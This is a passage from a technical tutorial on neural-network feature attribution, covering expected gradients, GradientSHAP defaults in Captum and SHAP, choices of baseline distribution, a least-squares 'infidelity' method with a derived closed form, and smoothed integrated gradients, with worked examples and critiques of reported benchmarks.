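3. Compute the gradient at x' + α(x − x') and multiply it, feature by feature, by x − x'.
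4. Average the k results to get the attributions. For each feature, also divide the standard deviation of its k results by √k, which gives the standard error.
5. Run the model on a large sample of baselines to estimate the mean output, and compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) minus that mean.

The method computes one gradient per draw, whereas running full IG for each of 100 baselines, at 50 steps each, would take 5,000 gradients. Step 5 takes little compute because it only runs the model forwards.

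Erion and colleagues needed this reduction in computation because they computed attributions during training, to penalise a model for attributions they considered implausible. One draw per training example was enough, since the errors averaged out over many training steps. They took the baselines from the other examples in the same batch, which avoided loading extra data. When explaining a single prediction, there are no later steps over which errors can average out, and they used 100 draws for the attribution maps in their paper.

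### Why the completeness gap closes slowly

In the running example, the share from one noisy baseline has a standard deviation of 0.143 if the program integrates the whole line accurately. Averaging over 100 baselines divides this by 10, to 0.014. The one-gradient method is less accurate because it samples the slope for feature 1 at a single random position, and that slope rises from about 0 to 1 along the line. One draw has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.033.

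The table gives the standard deviations for several ways of spending the gradients.

| Baselines | Positions on each line | Gradients | Feature 1's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, random | 100 | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 1, evenly spaced across the draws | 100 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10 midpoints | 100 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 10 midpoints | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

The error of a random average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. With random positions, the typical completeness gap falls to 5% of the total after about 145 draws and 1% after about 3,600. IG with one clean baseline and right-hand points reached 1% with 100 steps, because the error of an evenly spaced sum shrinks faster. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that expected gradients also converged more slowly than IG on a real image network, given the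 same number of samples.

Most of the gap in the first row comes from the random positions, not from the baselines. The positions don't have to be random, so in the second row the 100 draws use 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, in shuffled order. This halves the error in the share without extra computation.

The third row has the smallest gap of the three schemes that use 100 gradients, but its shares are the least accurate. The gap can be zero with very few baselines. If a program integrates each line exactly, the attributions for five baselines add up to f(x) minus the mean output of those five, even if the baselines represent D badly. Only the standard errors show that five baselines are too few, and Mei and Lin recommend computing them alongside the gap. When each line has several positions, the standard error should come from the differences between baselines, because positions on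 the same line are not independent draws. With evenly spaced positions, the formula in step 4 overstates the error.

### GradientSHAP in common software

Software often calls this method GradientSHAP. *Expected Gradients*, a documentation page for the R package innsight, treats the two names as synonyms, but implementations differ in their defaults and in whether they add noise to the input.

Captum describes its version as adding white noise to the input, then choosing a random baseline and a random point on the line between the two. The noise has a default standard deviation of 0, so by default Captum computes ordinary expected gradients. It also uses only 5 draws by default, which in the running example gives a standard deviation of 0.15 for each share and 0.27 for a total of 1.

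The SHAP library uses 200 draws by default, which would reduce those figures to 0.024 and 0.043. It can return the variances with the attributions. Its smoothing setting is 0 by default, and SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* explains that changing it adds SmoothGrad-style smoothing.

Turning on input noise in Captum changes the total again, because each line ends at a noisy copy of the input. On average, the attributions then add up to the mean output over the noisy copies minus the mean output over the baselines. For the model x₁² at x₁ = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the first term from 1 to 1.04. Captum's completeness check uses the same noisy copies, so it doesn't detect the difference between that term and f(x).

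In Captum, that check returns one gap for every draw. In the running example these gaps have a standard deviation of 0.60 even though nothing is wrong, so a user has to average them before judging convergence. The underlying noise routine is documented as returning the average, but it returns the separate values.

Both libraries leave the choice of baselines to the user. Captum recommends supplying more than one, because with a single baseline and no noise, GradientSHAP is IG with randomly placed steps. The sample code on the *gradient shap* page of Interpreto, a library that explains language models, sets a single baseline of zero and a noise level of 0.1. Someone who copies it gets no average over real background texts, although the name GradientSHAP suggests one.

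The name GradientSHAP also suggests Shapley values, which the method only approximates. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms*, the approximation assumes that the features are independent and that the explanation is linear between the inputs and the baselines. With a single baseline, GradientSHAP converges to the IG attributions, which can differ from the Shapley values, as they did for min(x₁, x₂).

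### What each distribution assumes

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the question of whether using a distribution only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline, since the user must now choose D instead of x'. Each choice of D is an assumption about what an absent feature would have been.

| Distribution | Value of an absent feature | Correlation between features |
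|---|---|---|
| Training data | any value in the data, as often as it occurs there | preserved within each baseline |
| Uniform noise | any allowed value, all equally likely | none |
| Gaussian noise around a clean baseline | something close to the clean value | none, if the noise is independent |

**Gaussian noise around a clean baseline** suits a reference that is right in principle but imprecisely known, such as an estimated mean. It can't correct a badly chosen centre. For the patient with a blood sugar of 0, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL to the zero baseline, and counting negative readings as 0, raises the attribution from 0 to only about 0.03, although the risk is 1. Wider noise would raise the attribution further but would no longer describe measurement error.

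Yeh and colleagues proposed noisy baselines of this kind and fit the attributions to them by least squares instead of averaging gradients. Other methods centre the Gaussian on the input itself, so the attributions measure how the output at x differs from the outputs at points around it.

**Uniform noise** makes every value equally likely, so it suits pixels better than a feature like blood sugar, where most values between 0 and the highest possible reading are rare. It draws each pixel separately, so the resulting images look like television static. The network was not trained on such images, and its mean output over them may be far from the near-zero score that a neutral reference should have.

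Drawing baselines from the **training data** avoids static because each baseline is a whole, realistic example. However, the points between the baseline and the input may not be realistic. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that such blends generally lie outside the training distribution.

Correlation between features can greatly change their attributions even when each feature's own distribution stays the same. Suppose that both features in the product x₁x₂ are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. The mean output is then ρ, and each share at (1, 1) is (1 − ρ)/2. Each share is 0.5 and the total is 1 when the baselines are independent noise, but these fall to 0.05 and 0.1 when the baselines come from data with a correlation of 0.9. The total is small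 because the correlated features usually have the same sign, so their product averages 0.9, which is close to the output of 1.

A user can measure this effect by shuffling each feature separately across the training examples and recomputing the attributions. Shuffling preserves each feature's distribution but destroys the correlations between features. If the attributions change much, the explanation depends on the correlations in the background data as well as on the model.

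### What averaging does for blindness

A single baseline gives zero attribution to any feature whose value it matches. Averaging over D fixes this as long as D contains other values for that feature. In the running example, the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give zero attribution to one feature, but their attributions average to (1/2, 1/2).

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a test on handwritten digits with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness indicated the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network scored above 99%, and expected gradients with training-data baselines highlighted the patch. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A black baseline would assign the patch no attribution in any image of a 0, because the patch is black there too. Most training images have a brighter corner,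 so using them as baselines reveals the network's reliance on the patch.

A feature can still get zero attribution because positive and negative contributions cancel. For a linear model, the attribution of feature i is its weight times the difference between xᵢ and the feature's mean under D, as with a mean baseline. A feature at its mean therefore gets zero however wide the distribution is. In a nonlinear model with only one feature, the attribution is zero when the output equals the average output. A zero from cancellation is more defensible than the zero a black pixel gets from a black baseline, but a reader could still mistake it for evidence that the model ignores the feature.

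### Does averaging give better rankings?

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks, using synthetic data with correlated features. The benchmarks keep or remove the features that an attribution method ranks highest and measure the effect on the model. One benchmark keeps the features with positive attributions and masks the others with their means. On that benchmark, expected gradients scored 3.731, IG 3.667, the plain gradient 0.096 and random attributions 0.033.

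Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of the 18 benchmarks, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.000072. This is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 coin tosses, which assumes the benchmarks are independent. But they are variations on one test with the same kind of data, so a method that wins one will probably win others. The margins were also small, about 2% in the example above and at most 7%, whereas both methods were far ahead of the plain gradient on most benchmarks. This early result from 2019 supports a modest advantage for expected gradients over IG on data of this kind.

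*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested several baselines by removing the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Baselines drawn from training data or uniform noise did better than most alternatives. A single blurred copy of the photograph did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the advantage depended partly on the test. When the test removed a box around the centre of the attribution map, all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than random noise. Every method used 500 samples, which may have disadvantaged the distributions because they converge more slowly.

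### Should every baseline count equally?

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) favours averaging because it reduces the chance that one baseline dominates the result. With few baselines, one can still dominate. In the running example, averaging with equal weights over the four baselines compared earlier, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 5), gives attributions of (1.125, −0.125). The unusual baseline (0, 5) makes feature 2's share negative, although the attributions still sum to 1.

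Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object to equal weights for this reason. Their method computes IG for each baseline, ranks the pixels by attribution and counts how many top-ranked pixels it must mask to halve the model's score. Each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to that count, so baselines whose rankings put influential pixels first get more weight. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the weighted mean of the baseline outputs.

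The experiments covered seven image networks and six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two random images. Weighting improved the deletion score, which measures how fast the model's confidence falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, by 19% to 36%. The attributions' overlap with the object's outline improved by 6% to 19%. The method took about 3.5 seconds per image instead of 0.6.

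The deletion result follows partly from the method's design, because the method chooses its weights by a masking test much like the one used to score it. The overlap result is more independent of that design, though a network may legitimately use pixels outside the object. The comparison also provides little evidence about expected gradients with training data, since four of the six baselines were plain colours. Tran and colleagues found that discarding the baselines with the lowest weights left the scores almost unchanged. Users with a small set of hand-picked baselines might therefore get much of the benefit by leaving out the poor ones, if they can identify them in advance.

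Weighting creates a less obvious problem for anyone who uses the attributions as amounts. The weights depend on the picture, so, as with FRInGe, the totals for two pictures may be measured from different starting points. The weights also depend on the model, so linearity fails in general, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of their attributions.

### Zero and noise baselines for brain recordings

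*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* tested whether replacing a zero baseline with Gaussian noise changes the conclusions. The recordings came from 140 people, half of them with depression, and had 19 channels, one per scalp electrode. The study used IG with 100 steps and combined the attributions from 4,000 two-second segments into one importance score per channel.

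The network's inputs were standardised, so zero was each channel's average reading. Noise with the mean and variance of the standardised training data would have mean zero and standard deviation 1. The comparison in the methods section is therefore close to comparing a clean baseline with a noisy version of it.

The channel rankings remained fairly stable between the two baselines, which is reassuring for someone who wants to know which electrodes matter most. But the scores average the absolute values of the attributions over time and people, so individual attributions could change sign or size without affecting the order of the channels. It is also not entirely clear which baselines the study compared, because its results section describes the second one as "subject-specific" instead of Gaussian noise.

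The same study ran DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT's rules with a set of reference inputs, using 40 random training segments as the references. DeepSHAP's channel rankings agreed only weakly with those of the other methods, including IG, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.44. The correlation was 0.93 between IG and Grad-CAM, which locates influential regions from a network's later layers. The training-data references may have contributed to the disagreement, but DeepSHAP also divides credit by different rules than IG. Running expected gradients on the same 40 segments would separate the two effects, because it would change IG's baseline but not its rule for dividing credit.

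## Fitting attributions to a noisy baseline by least squares

Expected gradients computes a separate attribution for each noisy baseline and averages the results. Yeh and colleagues instead find the single set of weights that best fits all the noisy baselines. They use least squares, the method commonly used to fit a line to scattered points, and call the error they minimise "infidelity".

### What infidelity measures

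A perturbation I is a list of changes, one per feature. Subtracting it from the input gives the perturbed input x − I, and the output falls by f(x) − f(x − I). If feature i has the weight wᵢ, the weights predict a fall of

I·w = I₁w₁ + … + Iₙwₙ.

Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the predicted fall and the actual one:

infidelity = E[(I·w − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where the average runs over random perturbations I. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), take weights of 1/2 for both features. If the perturbation is (1, 1), both features drop to 0, the weights predict a fall of 1, and the output does fall by 1. If the perturbation is (1, 0), the weights predict a fall of 1/2, but the output still falls by 1, so the squared error is 1/4.

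These weights are amounts per unit of change, like the coefficients of a linear model. To get shares of the output that can be added up, we multiply each weight wᵢ by dᵢ, where d = x − x0 is the difference between the input and the clean baseline. Yeh and colleagues call the weights a local explanation and the products a global one, and they compare the two separately. The local version of IG is the average slope along the line, without the input-minus-baseline factor.

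The best weights depend on the perturbations. The table gives them for five kinds of perturbation, using the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) as the example. Both features differ from the zero baseline by 1, so each feature's weight equals its share.

| Perturbation | Best weights | Result for x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature changes by a tiny amount | the gradient | (1, 1) |
| One feature drops to zero | occlusion, the fall in output when that feature is removed | (1, 1) |
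| A random subset of features drops to zero, with suitable probabilities | the Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) |
| The whole input moves to one fixed baseline | any complete attribution | any pair that adds up to 1 |
| The whole input moves to a noisy baseline | the noisy-baseline optimum | (0.444, 0.444) for noise of 0.5 |

Yeh and colleagues prove the first four correspondences and introduce the fifth method. Their formula for the Shapley probabilities gives infinite weight to removing every feature at once, which forces the Shapley values to add up to the full change in output. The noisy-baseline method has no such constraint on its weights.

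### From one equation to many

With a single fixed perturbation, I = x − x0, the perturbed input is always the baseline. The average disappears and infidelity becomes one squared error:

(d·w − (f(x) − f(x0)))².

For a fixed baseline, infidelity is zero exactly when the shares dᵢwᵢ add up to f(x) − f(x0), which is the completeness axiom. IG therefore has zero infidelity, but so do the weights (5, −4) in the running example, because completeness gives only one equation for the weights.

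Yeh and colleagues then replace the fixed baseline with x0 + e, where e is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The perturbation becomes I = x − x0 − e, and each draw of e gives its own completeness equation. They say the weights that minimise the resulting infidelity satisfy a "robust variant of the completeness axiom".

Three baselines are enough to see the effect on the running example:

- The baseline (0, 0) requires w₁ + w₂ = 1.
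- The baseline (0.2, −0.2) requires 0.8w₁ + 1.2w₂ = 1.04.
- The baseline (−0.2, 0.2) requires 1.2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.04.

The weights (5, −4) satisfy the first equation but predict a fall of −0.8 for the second baseline, where the true fall is 1.04. So adding noise to the baseline rules out many attributions that would satisfy completeness for a single baseline. But no weights satisfy all three equations, because the last two hold only if both weights are 0.52, and those weights miss the first equation by 0.04. Least squares gives 0.513 for each weight.

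IG satisfies all of these equations because it computes a new attribution for each baseline. The least-squares method must use the same weights for every baseline, which is a much stronger requirement and can be met only approximately for most nonlinear models.

### The regression and the recipe

Setting the derivative of infidelity to zero gives the usual equations of linear regression:

E[I Iᵀ] w = E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))].

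Here I Iᵀ is the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is IᵢIⱼ. Each draw is one data point in a regression that predicts the fall in output from the changes in the features, with no constant term.

If the matrix on the left can be inverted, the solution is unique. Yeh and colleagues write it as

w = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I Iᵀ G],

where G is the vector of average slopes that IG computes between x − I and x. They describe this as smoothing IG over many perturbations, much as SmoothGrad smooths gradients, with I Iᵀ as an unusual kind of weighting.

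The comparison is correct, but it can suggest that the formula keeps more of IG than it does. By completeness, the product Iᵀ G is the total change in output. The formula uses only that total, not how IG divides it among the features. As the paper points out, replacing IG with any other complete method would give the same answer.

It also means that a program needs no gradients:

1. Choose the output f, the input x, the clean baseline x0, the noise standard deviation s and a number of draws. Yeh and colleagues used 20,000 draws per image.
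2. For each draw, add Gaussian noise to x0, run the model on the result, and record the perturbation I and the fall in output.
3. Average the matrices I Iᵀ, and average the vectors I multiplied by the fall in output.
4. Solve for w. If the matrix cannot be inverted, add a small number to each entry on its diagonal, or use a pseudo-inverse.
5. Multiply each weight by dᵢ to get the shares. Compare their sum with f(x) minus the mean output over the noisy baselines.
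6. Estimate the infidelity on fresh draws.

Step 6 needs fresh draws because regression can overfit. With fewer draws than features, the weights can match every draw exactly and still predict new ones badly. Each image in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so 20,000 draws give about 25 per pixel. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the matrix would have almost 23 billion entries. Yeh and colleagues report the noisy-baseline method only for MNIST because, they say, responses to changes in single pixels make more sense for greyscale images. For another of their methods, they merged the pixels of ImageNet photographs into blocks of four to save memory.

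When every feature receives independent noise, the exact matrix is always invertible. The small diagonal term is needed when there are too few draws or some features get no noise.

### A closed form

Yeh and colleagues stop at the general formula. With independent Gaussian noise of the same size in every feature, it simplifies to an expression that doesn't appear in their paper and is worked out here from their formula. It needs two quantities besides d and s, both of which involve the smoothed model, meaning the model's output averaged over the noise:

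- D is f(x) minus the smoothed model's output at x0. This is the total that completeness in expectation requires.
- g is the smoothed model's gradient at x0, which describes how the output responds, on average, to small changes near the baseline.

The perturbation is d − e, and e has mean zero and variance s² in each feature. The average of I Iᵀ is therefore d dᵀ plus s² on the diagonal. On the right-hand side, the part with d averages to d × D. The part with the noise is the average of e × f(x0 + e), which equals s²g by Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian noise. This gives

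(d dᵀ + s² × identity) w = dD + s²g.

A standard formula for inverting such a matrix (Sherman–Morrison) then gives the solution:

w = g + d × (D − d·g) / (|d|² + s²),

where |d|² is the sum of the squared differences dᵢ². Multiplying by dᵢ turns the weights into shares:

shareᵢ = dᵢgᵢ + dᵢ² × (D − d·g) / (|d|² + s²).

The first term is gradient × input, except that the gradient comes from the neighbourhood of the baseline. If the model were linear, the first terms would add up to D across the features, and the second term would be zero. For any other model there is usually a remainder, D − d·g, which the second term divides among the features in proportion to their squared distances from the baseline, regardless of how the model uses them.

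The closed form also makes the method feasible for large inputs, because a program can estimate g by averaging gradients over noisy baselines without building the matrix.

Infidelity itself splits up in a similar way:

infidelity = (d·w − D)² + s² × |w − g|² + R.

The first term penalises shares with the wrong total. The second penalises weights that differ from the smoothed gradient at the baseline. R is the error that remains because the model is not linear around the baseline, and no choice of weights can reduce it. The best weights balance the first two terms, so they generally make neither zero.

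### Two small cases and two variations

The table shows results from the closed form with s = 0.5, which is large enough to make the effects visible. Expected gradients uses the same noise. The input is (1, 1) and the clean baseline is (0, 0) except where the first column lists other values.

| Model | Least-squares shares | Their sum | Expected gradients | Required total D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
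| x₁x₂ | (0.444, 0.444) | 0.889 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| x₁x₂, clean baseline (0.2, −0.2) | (0.104, 0.833) | 0.937 | (0.32, 0.72) | 1.04 |
| x₁² | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.667 | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 |
| x₁², input (1, 3) | (0.073, 0.659) | 0.732 | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 |

For x₁x₂, the smoothed model's output and gradient are both 0 at (0, 0), so D is 1 and the g term is 0. Each weight is 1/(2 + 0.25), or 0.444. The weights sum to 0.889 rather than 1, so the "robust variant" of completeness fails even on average over the noise, whereas the attributions from expected gradients sum to 1.

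The third row shows a more serious problem, because the model x₁² ignores feature 2, yet both features get 0.333. The smoothed gradient at the baseline is again zero, because x₁² is flat there and the noise is symmetrical. All of D is therefore left as a remainder, which the method splits between the features according to their squared distance from the baseline. Both features are 1 away from the baseline, so each gets half. This violates the dummy property, which expected gradients satisfies with (0.75, 0).

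The attribution error grows as the ignored feature moves further from the baseline. At (1, 3), feature 2 has nine times the squared distance of feature 1 and gets nine times the credit, although changing it would not affect the output.

This happens because the regression has no constant term. Feature 2 changes by 1 − e₂, which averages 1, and the fall in output is also positive on average, so feature 2's weight helps to predict that average fall, as a constant would. If the regression had a constant, the best weights would be g itself, and an ignored feature would get zero. But in the first and third rows of the table, g is zero for both features, so the constant would account for the entire change in output and leave nothing to attribute to the features.

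Reducing the noise doesn't solve the problem. As s approaches zero, the weights for x₁² at (1, 1) approach (1/2, 1/2), with perfect completeness and near-zero infidelity. In this limit, the method picks the complete weights closest to the gradient at the baseline. This is a reasonable way to choose among the many complete attributions, but a feature the function ignores gets zero weight only if it has its baseline value or there is no remainder to divide.

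The wrong attribution has the lower infidelity here. The weights (0.333, 0.333) have an infidelity of 0.188, while (0.75, 0), the attribution from expected gradients, has 0.266. Even the best weights that assign zero to feature 2, (0.6, 0), have an infidelity of 0.238. A low infidelity therefore does not show that an attribution identifies the features the model uses.

How the method divides the remainder also depends on the features' units. If we record feature 2 in a unit ten times smaller, its distance from the baseline becomes ten times larger, and with the same s its part of the remainder grows by a factor of 100 relative to the others. This change does not affect IG. Scaling each feature's noise to its unit removes the dependence, because the method then divides the remainder according to how many standard deviations each feature is from its baseline value.

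### How large the error in the total is

From the closed form, the shares add up to

D − (D − d·g) × s² / (|d|² + s²).

The error is a fraction of the remainder, and the fraction is small when |d|² is much larger than s². For an input of (1, 1) and a zero baseline, |d|² is 2, so the fraction is 33% when s is 1, 11% when s is 0.5, 2% when s is 0.2 and 0.5% when s is 0.1.

The error is much smaller for images because |d|² is summed over all the pixels, while s² is the noise variance of one pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, MNIST pixel values have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so |d|² is about 88 for a typical digit against a black baseline. With s = 0.5, the error is only 0.3% of the remainder. The dummy problem doesn't shrink with the error, because the method still distributes nearly all of the remainder among the pixels in proportion to their squared brightness.

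The sum can also be too large. In the one-variable ReLU example, the output rises at a slope of 1 near the baseline and then levels off, so extrapolating from the baseline gives a rise of 2 when the true rise is 1. The remainder is −1, and with s = 0.2 the sum is 1.01.

To get an exact total, one can constrain the fit so that d·w = D. This changes the closed form only by replacing |d|² + s² in the denominator with |d|². For x₁x₂, the constrained fit gives (0.5, 0.5), and the infidelity rises slightly, from 0.174 to 0.188. For x₁², it gives (0.375, 0.375), which sums to the correct total of 0.75 but still gives credit to x₂, which the function ignores.

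### Stability when the clean baseline moves

The second row of the table of cases tests the method on the problem that motivated it, a misplaced baseline. Estimating the clean baseline as (0.2, −0.2) instead of (0, 0) changes the least-squares shares from 0.444 each to 0.104 and 0.833. The same error moves the shares from both expected gradients and IG from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.32, 0.72). In this example, the least-squares shares therefore change more than those of IG, even though the noise is larger than the error in the baseline.

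The smoothed gradient at the baseline causes this. For x₁x₂ it is (0, 0) at the first baseline and (−0.2, 0.2) at the second at any noise level, because averaging over symmetric noise doesn't change this function's gradient. IG also uses gradients near the baseline, but it averages them with those along the rest of the line. Smoothing could help more for a model with sharp kinks near the baseline, where the plain gradient jumps.

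"Robust" in the paper's sense means that one set of weights predicts the output change reasonably well for many nearby baselines. This is useful, but it doesn't imply that the weights stay the same when someone measures the centre of the noise again.

### Why the maps look like digits

On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that the noisy-baseline maps showed the digits clearly and were cleaner than gradient maps. The maps also highlighted some black areas, such as the space at the top of a 6 and the long tails of a 3. They interpret these as areas where brighter pixels would raise the prediction score.

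The closed form suggests a more cautious reading of both features. With a black baseline, d is the picture of the digit, so the map of weights is g plus that picture scaled by a single constant. If a network never used the bottom half of the image, g would be zero there, but the map would normally still show the bottom half of the digit. A clear digit in the map is therefore not evidence that the network relied on those pixels.

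The copy is more visible when the remainder is larger, so it would be faint for a nearly linear model. A network that recognises shapes probably responds to a whole digit quite differently from how it responds to faint single pixels on a black background, so its remainder may be large. One can check by plotting g and the multiple of d as separate maps.

Where a pixel is black in the input, dᵢ is zero and the weight is gᵢ, which doesn't depend on the input. So two pictures of a 6 must have the same weight at every pixel that is black in both, if the explained output is the score for 6 each time. The bright region at the top of a 6 therefore shows how that score responds to brightening those pixels in a noisy, nearly black image. The response in the picture of the 6 itself could differ, and the simplest way to check is to brighten the region in that picture and run the network again.

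This argument assumes unclipped Gaussian noise, as in the paper's definition. Clipping every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 would remove about half of the noise around a black baseline, and the closed form would no longer be exact.

With a fixed baseline, the matrix can't be inverted, and adding a small diagonal term makes the solution a multiple of d. The map would then be a perfect copy of the digit for any network that scores the digit differently from black.

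### The MNIST scores

Yeh and colleagues compared the method with three others, each with and without smoothing, on a network with over 99% accuracy. Smoothing averages over 200 copies of the image, with every pixel value moved by up to 0.2. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Scores are averages over 50 images, and lower is better in both columns.

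| Method | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 0.86 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.84 | 0.23 |
| IG | 2.75 | 0.77 |
| IG, smoothed | 1.52 | 0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 1.84 | 0.23 |
| Noisy-baseline optimum | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The noisy-baseline method has by far the lowest infidelity in this column, which uses the same noisy-baseline perturbations that the method was fitted to. Apart from sampling error, no other method could have scored lower, and Yeh and colleagues call the result expected. The size of the gap is more informative. According to InterpretDL, a software library that includes the infidelity metric, the paper's official code uses the network's raw class scores. On that scale, the typical prediction error is the square root of the infidelity, or about 0.7 for the best possible weights, 1.2 for smoothed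 IG and 1.7 for plain IG. Even the best weights leave a noticeable error, and plain IG's error is more than twice as large.

IG does badly here even though its attributions are complete for the clean baseline. The clean baseline doesn't constrain the weights of black pixels, because those pixels don't change between the baseline and the input. Under noise they do change, and a wrong weight at any of the 784 pixels adds to the error. By the three-term split of infidelity, a weight is wrong if it differs from the smoothed gradient at the baseline. IG's weights generally do differ, because IG averages slopes along the whole line to the input. This difference isn't a fault if the goal is to explain what happened between the baseline and the input.

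The comparison omits the most natural alternative, the smoothed gradient at the baseline, used alone. Scoring it would show how much of the method's success comes from g and how much from the added copy of the digit.

The scores also say nothing about totals. Before computing infidelity, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each method's weights by whatever single number gave the lowest score. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write this factor as

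β = E[(I·w) × (f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(I·w)²].

The scaling is fair to methods such as the gradient, whose overall size is arbitrary. But it discards the attributions' original total, which is what completeness constrains. In the running example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have the right total, while weights of 5 and 5 are ten times too large. Scaling turns both pairs into 0.444 and 0.444, so both get the same infidelity as the optimum.

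In the max-sensitivity column, the noisy-baseline method is about twice as stable as plain IG but less stable than the smoothed methods. Yeh and colleagues scaled every map to the same length before this test, so small attributions gain no advantage. They estimated each score from 50 random changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The closed form suggests why the method is fairly stable without smoothing around the input. It takes gradients only near the baseline, so when the input moves, g stays the same and the weights change only through d and the output f(x).

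Smoothing the optimum in the same way would probably reduce its max-sensitivity further, but could only raise its infidelity, which is already at the minimum. For other methods, the paper proves that smoothing lowers both under certain conditions.

The evidence for the method is therefore thin. The experiment used 50 digits and one network and reported no measure of spread, and the method was almost certain to do well on the main score. The max-sensitivity result is more independent, but the experiment did not vary the clean baseline.

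### The noise level, and what became of the method

Yeh and colleagues don't state the standard deviation s of the noise on MNIST. When s is small, g is close to the ordinary gradient at a black image, but when s is large, it describes how the network responds to something like television static. Infidelity also multiplies the squared error in every weight by s², so scores for different noise levels are not comparable. Sarpong and Commey count the distribution of perturbations among the five choices that define an attribution, so the definition here is incomplete without s.

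Later software provides no substitute value. The example code for infidelity in Captum draws Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, and BEExAI, a library for evaluating explanations, uses the same default. But BEExAI adds the noise to the input, so it tests points close to x rather than the step from x to a baseline. InterpretDL covers squares of the image with grey instead of adding noise.

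As these examples suggest, other researchers have mostly used infidelity to benchmark existing methods, not to compute attributions. Gevaert and colleagues do use the noisy-baseline version, again without giving a noise level. They rescaled their images so that zero is the average pixel value, which centres their noise on a uniform average image rather than a black one. They test 14 attribution methods, including IG, expected gradients and SmoothGrad, but not the least-squares weights that minimise infidelity.

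## Adding noise around the input instead of the baseline

In the methods so far, the noise surrounded a clean baseline such as zero or the mean input. Other methods add Gaussian noise around the input, and IG can use the resulting noisy copies in two ways. Smoothed IG computes attributions for the noisy copies, all with the same fixed baseline, and averages them. With an input-centred baseline, the input stays unchanged and its noisy copies serve as the baselines. For the running example, x₁x₂ at (1, 1), smoothed IG gives the usual (1/2, 1/2), while the input-centred baseline gives (0, 0).

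### SmoothGrad

Both procedures borrow from SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, designed to clean up speckled gradient maps. They suspected that a network's slopes fluctuate over distances too small for a person to see. To illustrate this, they moved a photograph in tiny steps towards a slightly noisy copy that looked the same. The slopes for one pixel changed considerably along the way, although the network classified every intermediate picture correctly. They therefore average the slope over noisy copies of the input:

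SmoothGradᵢ(x) = E[∂f/∂xᵢ (x + e)],

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. They suggest setting s to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, for a bounded model, this average is exactly the gradient of the smoothed model, whose output at x is E[f(x + e)]. Sarpong and Commey warn that the identity fails if a program averages the absolute values of the slopes. For example, the function |x| has slopes of 1 and −1 on either side of 0. These average to 0, the slope of the smoothed curve at its lowest point, but their absolute values average to 1.

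Smoothing the gradient doesn't make the attributions satisfy completeness. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the average gradient is (1, 1) at any noise level, so multiplying each component by its input and adding the results still gives 2, twice the function's output.

### Averaging IG over noisy inputs

Smilkov and colleagues point out that the same averaging works with any gradient-based method, including IG. Smoothed IG is

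E[IGᵢ(x + e, x')].

For each noisy copy, the attributions add up to f(x + e) − f(x'). The second term is the same for every copy, so the averages add up to

E[f(x + e)] − f(x'),

which is the smoothed model at x minus the original model at the baseline.

In the running example, a noisy input (1 + e₁, 1 + e₂) gives each feature a share of (1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)/2. If the two errors are independent with mean zero, the average share is 1/2 and the total is still 1. Where the model bends, the average total can differ from the model's output at the original input. The one-variable ReLU example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), outputs 1 at its kink, x = 1. With s = 0.2, the smoothed output there is 0.92, so the attribution is also 0.92.

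Checking completeness on the same noisy copies used to compute the attributions tests only how accurately the integral was approximated, as with Captum's GradientSHAP. Comparing the model's mean output on those copies with f(x) shows how far the smoothing has changed the quantity being explained.

In return, the shares become more stable. In the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example, moving the input from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99) switched all the IG credit from one feature to the other. Smoothed IG with s = 0.2 moves only from (0.46, 0.43) to (0.43, 0.45). Its total is about 0.89 at both inputs, because adding noise to the two numbers lowers their minimum on average.

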